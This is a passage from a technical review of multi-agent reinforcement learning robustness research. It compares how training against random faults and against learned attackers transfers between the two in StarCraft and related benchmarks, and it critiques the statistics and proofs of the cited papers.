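| Trained with ROMANCE, tested under random attacks | 85% | 54% | 74% |

With all three algorithms, more protection transferred from attacks to random faults than the other way, although the difference was small with QPLEX.

### From random faults to attacks

Training with random disturbances helped teams withstand attackers. Under the Wolfpack attack, the QMIX team trained this way won 63.5% of its games, while the ordinary team won 39.4%. Both teams won about 99% of undisturbed games, so better general play can't explain the gap. The comparison is less clear with VDN because the ordinary team was weak on one map even without an attack.

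This result is compatible with the calculation in the previous section, where a random agent almost never produced a particular five-step attack. An attacker with a budget of four or eight steps only needs to interrupt one or more agents at a bad moment, and random disturbances sometimes do that too. These battles are probably closer to the tasks in which a single wrong action does serious damage.

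The protection was far from complete. Under the Wolfpack attack, random training achieved only 34% to 45% of WALL's gain. Against the ROMANCE attackers, it gained 7.3 points with QMIX, which is less than twice the standard error, assuming that runs on different maps varied independently.

Random training was also unreliable, because its benefit varied widely between algorithms and between runs. On the map with three Marines on each side, it raised the win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 20.5% to 89.0% for the VDN team, but only from 11.8% to 16.8% for the QPLEX team. The QMIX team's win rate rose from 31.0% to 57.4%, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points between runs.

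On three of the six maps, random training left the VDN team worse off against the ROMANCE attackers:

| Map (VDN) | Random attack: ordinary team, random training | ROMANCE attackers: ordinary team, random training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 80.5, 83.0 | 69.5, 56.0 |
| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 96.5, 96.0 | 94.5, 84.0 |
| 10 mixed units on each side (MMM) | 95.0, 95.5 | 90.5, 85.5 |

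On these maps, the training had hardly improved the team's results under random attacks either. On the other three maps, it raised results under random attacks by 17 to 36 points and also improved results against the ROMANCE attackers. This suggests first checking whether training on random faults visibly helps with random faults. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to help with deliberate attacks.

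The Wolfpack column shows how the randomly trained and ROMANCE teams performed against an attack that neither had met in training. Random training was ahead by 4.4 points with QMIX and 3.6 with VDN, and ROMANCE was ahead by 4.1 with QPLEX. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For QMIX, the spread on the individual maps implies a standard error of about 4.6 points. Training against learned attackers therefore had no clear advantage over random training when teams faced a new kind of attacker.

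### From attacks to random faults

Adversarial training protected teams against random disturbances, but how much depended on the attackers they had trained with. With QMIX, training against a single learned attacker (RARL) gave no protection. The RARL team won 78.0% of games under random attacks, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary team. This may be partly because the RARL team played worse in general, since it also lost more undisturbed games. The team trained against RAP's population of attackers won 86.0%, and the team trained against ROMANCE's evolving population won 87.8%. The team trained against random attacks won 89.4%, which is hardly different from ROMANCE given the variation between runs.

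Variety among attackers therefore seems to matter for this kind of transfer. A single attacker tends to settle on a few moments and victims, while random faults can affect any agent at any time, so a team that has trained against many different attackers has practiced more of those situations. The results with VDN and QPLEX partly support this explanation. With both, RAP did better than RARL under random attacks, but ROMANCE, which encourages variety more actively, did worse than RAP.

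WALL provides the best evidence that training against a strong attack also protects a team from milder failures. Under random attacks, WALL teams did better than teams trained on random attacks in 17 of the 18 combinations of map and algorithm. The exception was the three-Marine map with VDN, where the team trained on random attacks won 94.5% of games and the WALL team won 86.0%.

It is less certain that the improvement came from the hostility of the training attack. Lee and colleagues proposed WALL and searched for its best number of attacks and follow-up victims, but they left the competing methods at their original settings. WALL also overrode many actions in training. In the ten-agent battle, it allowed 16 attack steps per game, enough for four Wolfpack attacks. Each attack overrides one action in its first step and four in each of the next three, so a game could contain 52 overridden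 actions.

To separate the effect of hostile actions from the effect of how many actions are replaced, an experiment would have to replace the same 52 actions with random ones. Lee and colleagues came close in one variant, where they chose the moments and the follow-up victims at random. Teams trained under this variant were clearly weaker against the full Wolfpack attack. But the variant kept the harmful actions, so it shows the value of choosing targets and moments well, not the value of harmful behaviour itself. Teams also learned less when each attack had only one follow-up victim instead of several, so the number of members a disturbance affects at once is another possible explanation for WALL's advantage.

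### Random actions that did more harm than the attackers

On both of the maps with only Marines, random actions did more damage than ROMANCE's attackers did within the same limits, so those attackers were not the most harmful possible. Of all the results, this one fits worst with the idea that preparing for the worst covers everything else, and it doesn't show up in averages over six maps. The table gives the percentage of games won by teams trained with ROMANCE.

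| Algorithm | 3 Marines on each side: random attack, ROMANCE attackers | 8 Marines on each side: random attack, ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 71.6, 85.8 | 84.8, 90.9 |
| VDN | 79.0, 93.8 | 54.0, 76.5 |
| QPLEX | 64.9, 80.3 | 51.6, 80.7 |

Training raised the eight-Marine VDN team's win rate against ROMANCE attackers from 59.5% to 76.5%, but its win rate under random attacks rose only from 52.5% to 54.0%. The 76.5% was therefore not a minimum for all lesser failures, since the team's win rate under random attacks was more than 20 points lower. The team trained on random attacks won 88.5% of games under the same random attack.

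This result shows that these teams had not learned a max-min policy, because their attackers had missed harmful behavior that can occur by chance. It therefore does not refute the guarantee that such a policy provides. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers a possible reason. QMIX estimates the value of an agent's best action fairly well, but its estimates for other actions can be unreliable, so an attack that forces the lowest-rated action often just makes a unit move back and forth. Another possible explanation is that the random attack sometimes took over several agents in the same step, which would make it stronger than a ROMANCE attacker with the same budget.

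The weakness probably depends on the map. When Lin and colleagues controlled one Stalker for a whole game, its lowest-rated actions did slightly more harm than random ones. In the grid's results for the same pairing of armies, the ROMANCE attackers also harmed the ordinary QMIX team more than random actions did.

### A member that disappears

A team must respond differently to the permanent loss of a teammate than to a brief random override. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests permanent loss on the same six StarCraft maps by disabling one or two randomly chosen units. The teams include ordinary QMIX, a team trained on random actions, ROMANCE and WALL, each trained for ten million steps with five seeds. Most of the existing methods lost far more games once a unit was missing, which suggests that training with random overrides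 or attacks had not reliably taught teams to work with fewer members. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since M3DDPG did worse than a method trained with disabled agents.

A smaller army has a harder battle, so some drop is unavoidable, but a better response was possible. With one unit disabled, teams trained with IBAL, the paper's own method, won 88.4% of games on the eight-Marine map and 88.7% on the ten-unit map.

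IBAL also trains a team under attack. At the start of each episode, it divides the agents into two groups, the smaller with at most half of the team. It hides the groups from each other by setting parts of their observations to zero. It also occasionally replaces the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing. In the StarCraft replays, these replacement actions are usually retreats from the fight.

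A unit that has retreated out of its teammates' sight is much like a lost unit, so the agents practise fighting without part of their team during training. In replays, when the attack drives away the unit that heals the others, wounded units walk over to it for treatment and then return to the battle. With eight Marines, a healthy one moves forward to hold the line when another becomes vulnerable. These responses would be just as useful after an accident. Transfer here seems to depend much more on whether the training attack and the real failure leave the survivors with the same job than on whether anyone intends harm.

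One of the paper's smaller experiments compares random and harmful disturbance more directly. The researchers changed only how IBAL disturbs the selected parts of the observations. One variant added random noise, and another used gradients to find the most damaging direction in which to alter the inputs. The researchers then tested each team with one unit disabled.

| Disturbance of the selected observations in training | Games won, 8 Marines | Games won, 10 mixed units |
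|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Most damaging change | 38.5% | 77.6% |

On the Marine map, the team that trained with random noise won about twice as many games as the team that trained with the most damaging changes. The order was reversed on the other map, but the random-noise result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 22.1 points) that the difference may be due to chance. Training with the most damaging changes was not the best preparation for a simple loss on either map. The paper's explanation is that noise, random or harmful, leaves some information about the other group in place, while zeros remove it. Zeros are also the closest match to a missing teammate.

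### Agents that estimate who is hostile

Li, Guo and colleagues trained their teams only against hostile members, so their results concern transfer from attacks to random faults. The previous section described the network that estimates which teammates are hostile. It reads an agent's observations step by step and keeps a memory of earlier ones. For each member, training adjusts the estimate $b$, a probability between 0 and 1, to minimise

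$$-\theta\log b-(1-\theta)\log(1-b)$$

where $\theta$ is 1 if the member is hostile and 0 if it is not. The penalty is small for a confident correct estimate and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. On average it is lowest when $b$ equals the true frequency of hostile members among similar histories.

The estimates therefore depend on how common hostility is in training. Li, Guo and colleagues put no hostile agent in half of the training episodes and one, chosen uniformly at random, in the other half. In a team of four, each agent is hostile in one episode out of eight. If a teammate does something that is seven times as likely when it is hostile as when it is not, a well-trained network estimates a 50% chance that it is hostile. If only one real episode in 100 contains a hostile agent, the correct estimate is below 2%. A team trained at the higher rate may overestimate the chance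 that a healthy teammate is hostile when it does something slightly unusual.

The researchers updated the training attacker in every round and the team only in every fifth or tenth, to keep the attacker strong. Giving the attacker a higher learning rate instead had made training unstable. For the main test, they froze the finished team and trained a new attacker against each of its members, repeating this with five seeds. That gave 20 attacks in each of the two four-agent tasks, foraging and StarCraft, and ten in a two-agent matrix game. In other tests, one member acted at random, received false observations or followed an attack policy trained against a different algorithm.

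Against the new attackers, the team came close to the highest reward possible under attack in all three environments. Li, Guo and colleagues report that it also outperformed existing methods by a large margin when a member acted at random. Averaged over all the disturbances, its reward was higher than that of the other methods by 5.81% in the matrix game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft. These averages cover random teammates, false observations and several kinds of attacker, so they do not measure transfer to random faults alone.

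The tasks also made this transfer fairly easy, or impossible to measure. In the matrix game, two agents earn a reward by choosing the same action in one state and different actions in the other. If one agent picks between its two actions at random, the other earns half of the rewards on average whatever it does, so the test cannot show whether a defence is good. In StarCraft, the team had four Marines against three, and its units could not attack each other. Three Marines that can win while the fourth tries to mislead them should also win when the fourth acts at random, since the fourth may then occasionally hit an enemy. In foraging, the researchers switched off collisions so that an attacker could not win by blocking the others. This also ruled out accidents in which a broken robot blocks its teammates.

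None of the competing teams had trained on random faults. The results therefore support adversarial training over the other methods in the comparison, but they do not show whether it prepares a team for random faults as well as training on those faults would.

In one case from the same tests, protection clearly transferred in only one direction. RMAAC, a method trained against false observations, withstood them but failed when a teammate's actions changed. The team trained against harmful actions withstood both. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm only by changing what the misled agent does, so its teammates experience it as a change in actions. But false observations can provoke only some of the actions a hostile agent could take.

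### How hard the tests were

These papers use "random" for very different amounts of disturbance. Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested an ordinary QMIX team with random actions in a battle with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. The team won 80.4% of games in the first study and 3.4% in the second. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of disturbed steps, since Lee and colleagues allowed only eight per game while Lin and colleagues let one Stalker act at random throughout. Lee and colleagues' grid therefore concerns brief faults and provides little evidence about a teammate that stays broken.

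Attacks with equal budgets also differ in size, because Lee and colleagues counted disturbed time steps rather than disturbed actions. With eight Marines and a budget of four, a ROMANCE attacker can override four actions, while the Wolfpack attack can override ten (one in its first step and three in each of the next three steps). In the ten-agent battle with a budget of eight, ROMANCE can override 8 actions and Wolfpack 26. Some of the harm in the Wolfpack column comes from these additional overrides.

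The three-agent maps give a fairer comparison, because on them the Wolfpack attack has only one follow-up victim and overrides one action per step. On the three-Marine map, the Wolfpack attack was still much more harmful, cutting the ordinary QMIX team to 31.0%, compared with 66.5% under the ROMANCE attackers. But with three Stalkers against three Zealots, the ROMANCE attackers did more damage, leaving the team at 72.4%, compared with 84.4% under the Wolfpack attack.

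Random action also stands in for breakdowns that may look quite different, such as a freeze. In a StarCraft battle, random action is probably more harmful than a freeze, because a frozen Marine stays in place and draws some enemy fire, while a random one wanders off. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a randomly acting Marine also disrupted a neighbour's behaviour. A team that copes with random actions in StarCraft should therefore usually cope with a freeze. In Traffic Junction, a freeze may be more harmful, because a stalled car stays in the junction, while one acting randomly will probably leave at some point.

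The largest doubt is whether the test attackers were strong enough. Lee and colleagues trained them with separate random seeds so that no team would face an attacker it had met in training. This guards against memorisation, but an attacker that has not trained against the finished team may miss that team's particular weaknesses. The win rates in the attack columns are therefore only upper bounds on the worst-case win rates, and weak attackers make all the defences look better.

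WALL's protection was less general than its first results suggested. It won more than 90% of games under every attack in the grid. The following year, researchers from the same university group tested it under IBAL's new attack, which hides teammates from one another and drives some of them away, and its win rate fell sharply. It still often did well against the Wolfpack attack.

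## Does resistance to random noise predict resistance to attack?

Testing a team against an attacker takes effort because the attacker has to learn how to harm that particular team. Random noise is easy to add. If the teams that cope best with noise also coped best with attacks, designers could test with noise alone.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested thousands of trained teams under 13 kinds of disturbance, some random and some deliberately harmful. The teams in the main comparison had not been trained to withstand failures, so any robustness they had was a by-product of ordinary training. Robustness depended on the type and severity of the disturbance, but the results do not establish whether resistance to random noise predicts resistance to learned attacks.

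Six of the 18 tasks involve robotic hands, six involve quadrotor drones, three involve traffic and three involve voltage control in power grids. The researchers trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO. MAPPO adapts PPO, a common single-agent algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, and HAPPO is a related method for agents with different roles. They began with default settings, then changed one at a time, such as the learning rate or the size of the networks. Training 34 variants on 18 tasks, five times each, produced 3,060 models. They ran 27 tests on each model, for a total of 82,620 "experiments".

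### Robustness and resilience

One of the 27 tests had no disturbance, 13 measured robustness and 13 measured resilience. Robustness is the average return while a disturbance $u$ is present:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[J(\pi,u)\big]$$

Resilience is the return after the disturbance has ended. The disturbance first brings the team into some state $s_u$, and a new episode then starts from that state under normal conditions:

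$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\big[J(\pi\mid s_0=s_u)\big]$$

In a power grid, robustness means keeping the voltage steady despite faulty sensor readings, and resilience means restoring power after an earthquake causes a blackout.

Two examples with pairs of drones show how the two can come apart. In one, small errors in the drones' observations made them drift around their goals without settling, but they flew normally once the errors stopped. That team was resilient but not robust. In the other, the drones reached a shared goal despite extra obstacles, with only minor collisions. When they restarted close to the goal under normal conditions, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both struggled to settle. That team was robust but not resilient, apparently because it had little practice with starting so near the goal. (The appendix prints the headings of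 these two examples the wrong way round.)

When a teammate fails, the length of the fault determines which properties are tested. A robot that freezes briefly and then recovers tests both, while one that crashes permanently tests only robustness, because normal conditions never return.

### Three ways to disturb an action

Six of the disturbances alter what agents do. They follow the fault formula from the first section, with $\epsilon$ as the probability that a disturbing policy chooses the action. That policy takes one of three forms:

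- Random: it picks actions by chance, as a broken actuator might.
- Greedy worst-case: it picks the action with the lowest estimated value or, if the algorithm has no such estimates, the action that the agent's own policy is least likely to choose.
- Learned: it is a policy that reinforcement learning has trained to lower the team's reward.

The researchers applied each form either to all agents with $\epsilon=0.1$ or to a single agent with $\epsilon=0.2$. Six further disturbances falsify observations, again in random, greedy and learned versions that each target either one agent or all of them. A final disturbance changes the environment, for example the size of obstacles, and its score is the worst of 50 trials.

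With $\epsilon=0.2$, even the learned policy is far from a full takeover. It chooses harmful actions but not when they happen, like the intruder with an unreliable connection in the first section's table. The chance that it controls five given steps in a row is $0.2^5$, or one in 3,125, so it can hardly carry out a plan that needs several consecutive steps. However, the appendix contradicts the main text by giving the learned policy control of the single agent with a probability of 1. If the appendix is right, comparing random and learned disturbances of one agent doesn't isolate the effect of choosing harmful actions, because the learned disturbances are also five times as frequent.

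### What correlations between models can show

The researchers put scores from different tasks on a common scale, then calculated Pearson correlations across their models to find out whether models robust to one disturbance also tended to be robust to another. A correlation, $r$, is 1 when two scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

The paper shows the individual correlations only in a chart. Its text and appendices don't give the correlation between random and learned action disturbances, for one agent or for all. They also don't report any test of whether random, greedy and learned disturbances differ in this respect.

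Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the study measures robustness by the return under a disturbance, not by how much the disturbance lowers it. A team that is good at its task will tend to score well under every disturbance. If returns under noise and returns under attack each have a correlation of 0.9 with undisturbed performance, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. That could be mistaken for evidence that resistance to noise predicts resistance to attack, although undisturbed performance would predict returns under attack better.

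Measuring transfer requires comparing teams that trained with a disturbance to teams that did not, as in the StarCraft comparison by Lee and colleagues. A correlation between models' scores under noise and under attack does not measure transfer, because adding a constant to every model's score leaves the correlation unchanged. If random-fault training added 3 points to every model's score under noise, the correlation would be the same whether training added nothing to every score under attack, which would be no transfer, or 3 points, which would be complete transfer.

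### Different disturbances, different numbers of agents

The researchers tested two other divisions. They compared correlations within and between the three categories of disturbance (observations, actions and environment), and they compared disturbances of one agent with disturbances of all agents. Both tests use an $F$ statistic, which is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. A large value means the groups probably differ by more than chance.

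| Division | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, actions and environment | $F(2,153)=9.53$, $p<0.001$ | $F(2,153)=14.51$, $p<0.001$ |
| One agent and all agents | $F(1,142)=4.36$, $p<0.05$ | $F(1,142)=7.00$, $p<0.05$ |

The researchers conclude that robustness does not generalise across these divisions, and they describe the disturbances on either side as "uncorrelated". The tests support the weaker claim that correlations are lower across categories than within them, but do not show that the cross-category correlations are zero.

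The numbers in brackets suggest that the first test counted every pair of disturbances twice, since they imply 156 values and 13 disturbances form only 78 pairs. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the $F$ values. For the three categories, they would fall to about 4.7 and 7.1, still above the 3.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test of one agent against all agents used 144 values, although its 12 disturbances form only 66 pairs. A similar correction would lower its $F$ values to roughly 2 and 3, below the required 4.0. The difference between categories therefore looks fairly secure, but the difference between one agent and all agents may be due to chance.

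Disturbing all agents also changes the amount of disturbance, depending on team size. In a task with two agents, disturbing each 10% of the time replaces 0.2 actions per step on average, the same as disturbing one agent 20% of the time. In the largest power grid, which has 38 agents, disturbing each 10% of the time replaces an average of 3.8 actions per step, 19 times as many as disturbing one agent 20% of the time, and about 98% of steps contain at least one replaced action. This difference in amount alone could explain why a team withstands disturbance to one agent but not to all, or the reverse.

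Results from robust training methods are consistent with this, although reports on one method conflict. The researchers use the division between one agent and all agents to explain why M3DDPG, which prepares agents for small changes in everyone's behaviour, fails when a single agent departs strongly from its policy. For the division between categories, they cite EIR-MAPPO, Li, Guo and colleagues' method for estimating who is hostile. The researchers describe it as robust to altered actions but still vulnerable to false observations, whereas the original paper reported that it withstood both. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) had already warned, in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, that attackers may exploit one aspect of a team that is robust in another.

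### Good teams under severe disturbance

If resistance to noise mostly reflects how good a team is, it should predict robustness less well as disturbances grow more severe. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the link between undisturbed performance and robustness weakens in this way. The trend was close to a straight line, with $r=0.85$ for robustness and $r=0.76$ for resilience.

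The 0.85 measures how regularly the link between good cooperation and robustness weakens as the damage increases, not the strength of the link itself. The square of 0.85 is 0.72, so the size of the damage accounts for about 72% of the variation in the link's strength.

Simple arithmetic explains much of the trend. Let $C$ be a team's undisturbed score and $L$ the amount it loses under a disturbance. If $L$ is unrelated to $C$, the correlation between the undisturbed score and the disturbed score $C-L$ is

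$$r=\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_L^2}}$$

where $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_L$ are the standard deviations of $C$ and $L$ across teams. When losses vary a tenth as much as undisturbed scores, $r$ is 0.995. When they vary equally, it is 0.71, and when losses vary three times as much, it is 0.32. Severe disturbances usually leave more room for teams to differ in how much they lose, so undisturbed scores become less useful for predicting the result.

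The same trend appeared for each type of disturbance: random, greedy and learned. This suggests that the amount of damage affects the link whether or not the disturbance is deliberate. A team's good record under light noise is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle any severe disturbance, including an accidental one.

Training settings also had a large effect, influencing the results more than the choice of algorithm did in 9 of the 18 tasks. Choosing the best settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported. The settings also raised the robustness of teams trained with ERNIE, a general method for robust training, by 65.83%. When a carefully tuned robust method is compared with a baseline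 on default settings, some of its apparent advantage may therefore come from tuning. This strengthens the doubt about the StarCraft comparison, where Lee and colleagues tuned only their own defence.

Robustness can also change while undisturbed performance hardly does, so someone who tracks only undisturbed performance would miss most of the change. The researchers saved each team's version with the best combined score for undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience during training. On average, this version was 13.62% more robust than the final one, but its undisturbed performance was only 2.85% higher.

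### Exploration noise as accidental fault training

Disturbed actions were an exception, with only a weak trend ($r=0.37$, $p=0.19$), mainly because MADDPG teams held up unusually well when a single agent's actions changed. Without MADDPG, $r$ rose to 0.69 for robustness and 0.91 for resilience. The three algorithms did not differ significantly in overall robustness, because MAPPO and HAPPO did better under false observations.

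The researchers attribute MADDPG's advantage to exploration noise. MADDPG explores by adding a random number to each action, usually until training ends, so each agent learns alongside teammates whose actions are always slightly off. MAPPO and HAPPO instead reward policies for staying somewhat random. Their policies vary a lot at first but become nearly deterministic as they improve, so by the end of training each agent sees almost no randomness in its teammates' actions.

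If this explanation is right, MADDPG teams receive an unplanned form of random-fault training. The version in this study probably strengthens the effect. By default, its critics learn from the rewards of the next 20 steps, which the team earned with noisy actions, so the value estimates partly reflect how much the noise lowers rewards.

Exploration noise differs from the faults in the tests, however. It affects all agents at every step but changes each action only a little. MADDPG's actions here range from −1 to 1, and the default noise has a scale of 0.1. If the noise is normally distributed with that standard deviation, it almost never moves an action by more than 0.3. An action drawn uniformly from the whole range would differ from the intended one by more than 0.3 at least 70% of the time. MADDPG's advantage was also clearest when the disturbance affected a single agent, although its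 exploration noise affects all of them. That fits poorly with the researchers' claim that robustness does not carry over between disturbances to all agents and disturbances to one.

The researchers attribute MAPPO's and HAPPO's better results under false observations to their centralised critics. This explanation is also doubtful, because MADDPG has centralised critics too. Some other difference between the algorithms may explain both results.

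The study varied the noise scale from 0.001 to 1 and found that more noise did not consistently help MADDPG. The effect depended on the task, and the researchers suggest that large noise can push a good policy into bad situations. A regression on combinations of settings also found no significant effect on robustness from any alternative noise level. These results combine all 13 disturbances, so a benefit limited to disturbed actions might not show up. A more direct check would compare MADDPG teams trained at 0.001 and at 0.1 under each action disturbance separately. If the noisier training helped against random actions but not learned ones, it would protect only against accidents. A benefit against both would mean that ordinary exploration already provides some protection against attackers.

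## Training on selected faults and on graded attacks

A team learns little from most random faults because they do no harm, and training against a constant attacker can make it too cautious. Two methods from 2026 are meant to avoid both problems. MARTA, by Mguni and colleagues, causes occasional faults when they would do the most harm. BATPAL, which Kazari and Dán (2026) introduced in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, trains a team against attackers of several strengths.

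### How MARTA selects its faults

In slides for their talk at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Mguni and colleagues argue that a constant attacker is often the wrong model of a fault. Real failures tend to be sparse, and some situations matter much more for coordination than others. MARTA therefore adds two learners to an ordinary team during training. At each step the Switcher either does nothing or picks one agent. If it picks an agent, the Adversary chooses that agent's action, while the other agents follow their own policies. Each intervention costs the Switcher a fixed amount $c$, so its objective is

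$$\max_{g}\;-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\Big(R(s_t,a_t)+c\,\mathbf{1}[g_t\neq 0]\Big)\right]$$

where $g_t$ is the Switcher's choice at step $t$ and $g_t=0$ means no fault. The team maximises its ordinary return under these faults, and $c$ does not enter its score.

The Switcher benefits from causing a fault only if the fault lowers the team's expected return by more than the cost $c$. Suppose a car's fault lowers that return by 8 points inside a junction, 3 points at the entry to the road and 0.2 points on an open stretch. With $c=1$ the Switcher causes faults in the junction and at the entry, and with $c=5$ only in the junction. With $c=10$ it never intervenes, and the team trains as if there were no Switcher. As $c$ approaches 0, every harmful fault becomes worthwhile and the Switcher may intervene at every step, which is the constant attack that Mguni and colleagues wanted to avoid.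 In their Traffic Junction experiments, the Switcher caused fewer faults as $c$ rose, and it concentrated them at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave.

In an earlier example, one episode in ten contained a fault, but only one in 200 contained a fault at a moment that mattered. If a Switcher moves all those faults into the junction, the team gets 20 times as many useful examples from the same number of faults. But the team then trains as if cars broke down mostly in junctions, so it may become more careful there than the real fault rate justifies.

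The threshold also excludes small losses from training, even though they can add up. Once the team has learned to keep the damage from a fault below $c$, the Switcher gains nothing by causing that fault, so the team stops practising with it. With $c=1$, a fault that loses the team 0.9 points never appears in training, but ten such faults in one episode could lose it 9 points.

Since $c$ is in units of reward, a value that suits one task may be useless in another. Mguni and colleagues therefore also describe a version with a budget of $n$ faults, in which the Switcher can see how many it has left. The budget acts like a penalty that changes with the situation. Suppose the Switcher has one fault left, and using it now would lower the team's reward by 3 points. If there is a 0.5 probability of a later chance to lower the reward by 8 points, waiting gives an average reduction of 4 points, so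 the Switcher should wait. If the probability is only 0.25, the average is 2 points and it should use the fault now. As printed, the budget covers the whole of training, whereas attack budgets elsewhere in this field usually apply to a single game. Mguni and colleagues prove that the budgeted version converges but do not test it separately.

### Chosen timing, random or harmful behaviour

The Adversary comes in two versions. In one, the failing agent picks its actions at random, so only the timing is chosen to cause harm, as with the jammer in the first section's table. In the other, the Adversary learns to do as much damage as possible, so both timing and behaviour are chosen to cause harm. This is full sabotage, except that the Switcher receives a penalty for each step of it.

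The faults are usually short. In the paper's pseudocode, a fault ends after each step with a fixed probability. The researchers tried probabilities from 0.5 to 0.95, which give an average length of between one and two steps. A longer breakdown occurs only if the Switcher keeps choosing the same agent.

MARTA's sabotage version is close to ROMANCE, where trained attackers also choose the moment and the victim. ROMANCE uses a population of attackers and a fixed budget per game, while MARTA uses one Switcher and a cost. The MARTA paper does not compare the two methods, so it is unclear whether a cost works better than a budget.

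In the tests, a fault occurs at each step with a fixed probability $p$, whatever the situation. The failing agent acts at random or, in the harmful version, prefers actions with a low estimated value. The experiments therefore measure whether training on well-timed faults helps against randomly timed ones. None includes an attacker that chooses when to attack, so they don't show how well MARTA protects against sabotage.

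### Limits of the convergence proof

Mguni and colleagues prove that the game between the team and the Switcher has a single value, and that a form of Q-learning converges to it. The central step is to show that one round of updates multiplies the distance between any two sets of value estimates by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 100 points falls below 1 after about 460 rounds.

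The proof covers values stored in a table or computed as weighted sums of fixed features. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't extend directly to deep neural networks, which they use in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the Adversary always plays its best response and that the total number of faults is finite. In a footnote, the researchers treat random behaviour as a limiting case, but an Adversary that acts at random is not playing a best response, so the proof fits the sabotage version better.

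A less obvious limit lies in how the proof values a fault. For a state $s$, it uses

$$c+\min_{i,\,a^{i}}\;\max_{a^{-i}}\;Q(s,a^{i},a^{-i})$$

where $a^i$ is the failing agent's action and $a^{-i}$ are the actions of the others. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the healthy agents choose their actions as if they already knew which agent had failed and what it was doing. In the corridor example, the robot would see which corridor the attacker had blocked and would always get through, for a return of 1. If both must choose at the same time, the best guaranteed average is only 1/2. Real team members act simultaneously and on partial information, so the value in the proof may be higher than any team can secure in practice.

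### The gains over ordinary training

The main results compare QMIX teams with and without MARTA, averaged over three training runs. The two Marine maps and the mixed map have equal armies on both sides.

| Task | Chance of a fault per step | Return with QMIX | Return with QMIX and MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Junction | 0.1 | −54.2 | −48.2 | 11.1% |
| SimpleTag | 0.1 | 395.3 | 479.8 | 21.4% |
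| Level-Based Foraging | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 44.6% |
| StarCraft, 3 Marines | 0.2 | 1.14 | 2.45 | 114.9% |
| StarCraft, 8 Marines | 0.2 | 4.18 | 4.57 | 9.3% |
| StarCraft, 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots | 0.2 | 4.87 | 6.08 | 24.8% |

The percentages exaggerate some of these differences. The gain of 114.9% is a rise of only 1.31 points from a very low starting value. In Lin and colleagues' StarCraft experiment, a team that won almost every game averaged 20 points, and a team that lost every game still averaged 9.39. If the scale is similar here, both three-Marine teams probably lost nearly all their battles.

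Three runs are also too few to confirm several of the gains. With three runs in each group, a difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level. The reported spreads give ratios of about 4.9 for SimpleTag, 3.3 for the Stalkers and Zealots and 3.2 for the three Marines, but only 2.2 for Traffic Junction, 1.8 for foraging and 1.2 for the eight Marines. Chance could explain the last three gains.

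In foraging, switching from QMIX to VDN helped as much as adding MARTA to QMIX. Both teams had a return of 0.94, although the VDN team faced faults twice as often. Adding MARTA to VDN raised the return by only 3.2%. MARTA helped VDN more in other tasks, by 37.8% in Traffic Junction and 116.7% with three Marines, but the VDN results with three Marines varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain too.

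The paper describes its scoring inconsistently. The main text says it reports each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the team from some point in training), but the appendix says the returns in the table are averages over the last five evaluations. Selecting the best checkpoint makes any method look better than it is and favours methods whose results fluctuate a lot.

The gains are also hard to interpret because Mguni and colleagues do not say whether the failing agents behaved randomly or harmfully in each of these comparisons. They also do not make clear whether the plain QMIX teams trained with faults. If those teams did not, some of the gain might come simply from training with faults, rather than from the Switcher's timing of them.

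A separate experiment tests the timing more directly by replacing the Switcher with a random trigger, which causes a fault with probability $p$ at each step and picks the failing agent at random. In SimpleTag, the team that trained with the learned Switcher did much better. Lee and colleagues similarly found that their attack was less useful in training when it came at random moments. But Mguni and colleagues don't report whether the Switcher and the random trigger caused the same number of faults. If the numbers differed, the amount of practice could explain part of the result.

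Training on selected faults can also slow learning. In Traffic Junction, the QMIX team with MARTA finished training with a higher return than the ordinary QMIX team, but its average return over training was 42.1% worse. As the researchers raised the probability of a fault in that task, the ordinary team's performance fell quickly, while the MARTA team's held steady.

### When the faults change between training and use

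Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with EIR-MAPPO, the method of Li and colleagues in which agents estimate which teammate is hostile. The two methods performed about equally well when the same agent failed with the same probability in training and testing. When any agent could fail at any step of the test, unlike in training, MARTA did better in all four environments.

The reason may be how quickly the fault moved. EIR-MAPPO's agents judge a teammate by its behaviour over many steps, and in training any hostile member stayed the same throughout an episode. When a brief fault jumps from one agent to another, their estimate may be out of date almost as soon as they form it. MARTA's Switcher can choose a different agent at every step, so the changed faults may have differed less from what the MARTA team had trained on. Even so, MARTA did worse in Traffic Junction when the test faults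 differed from the training faults.

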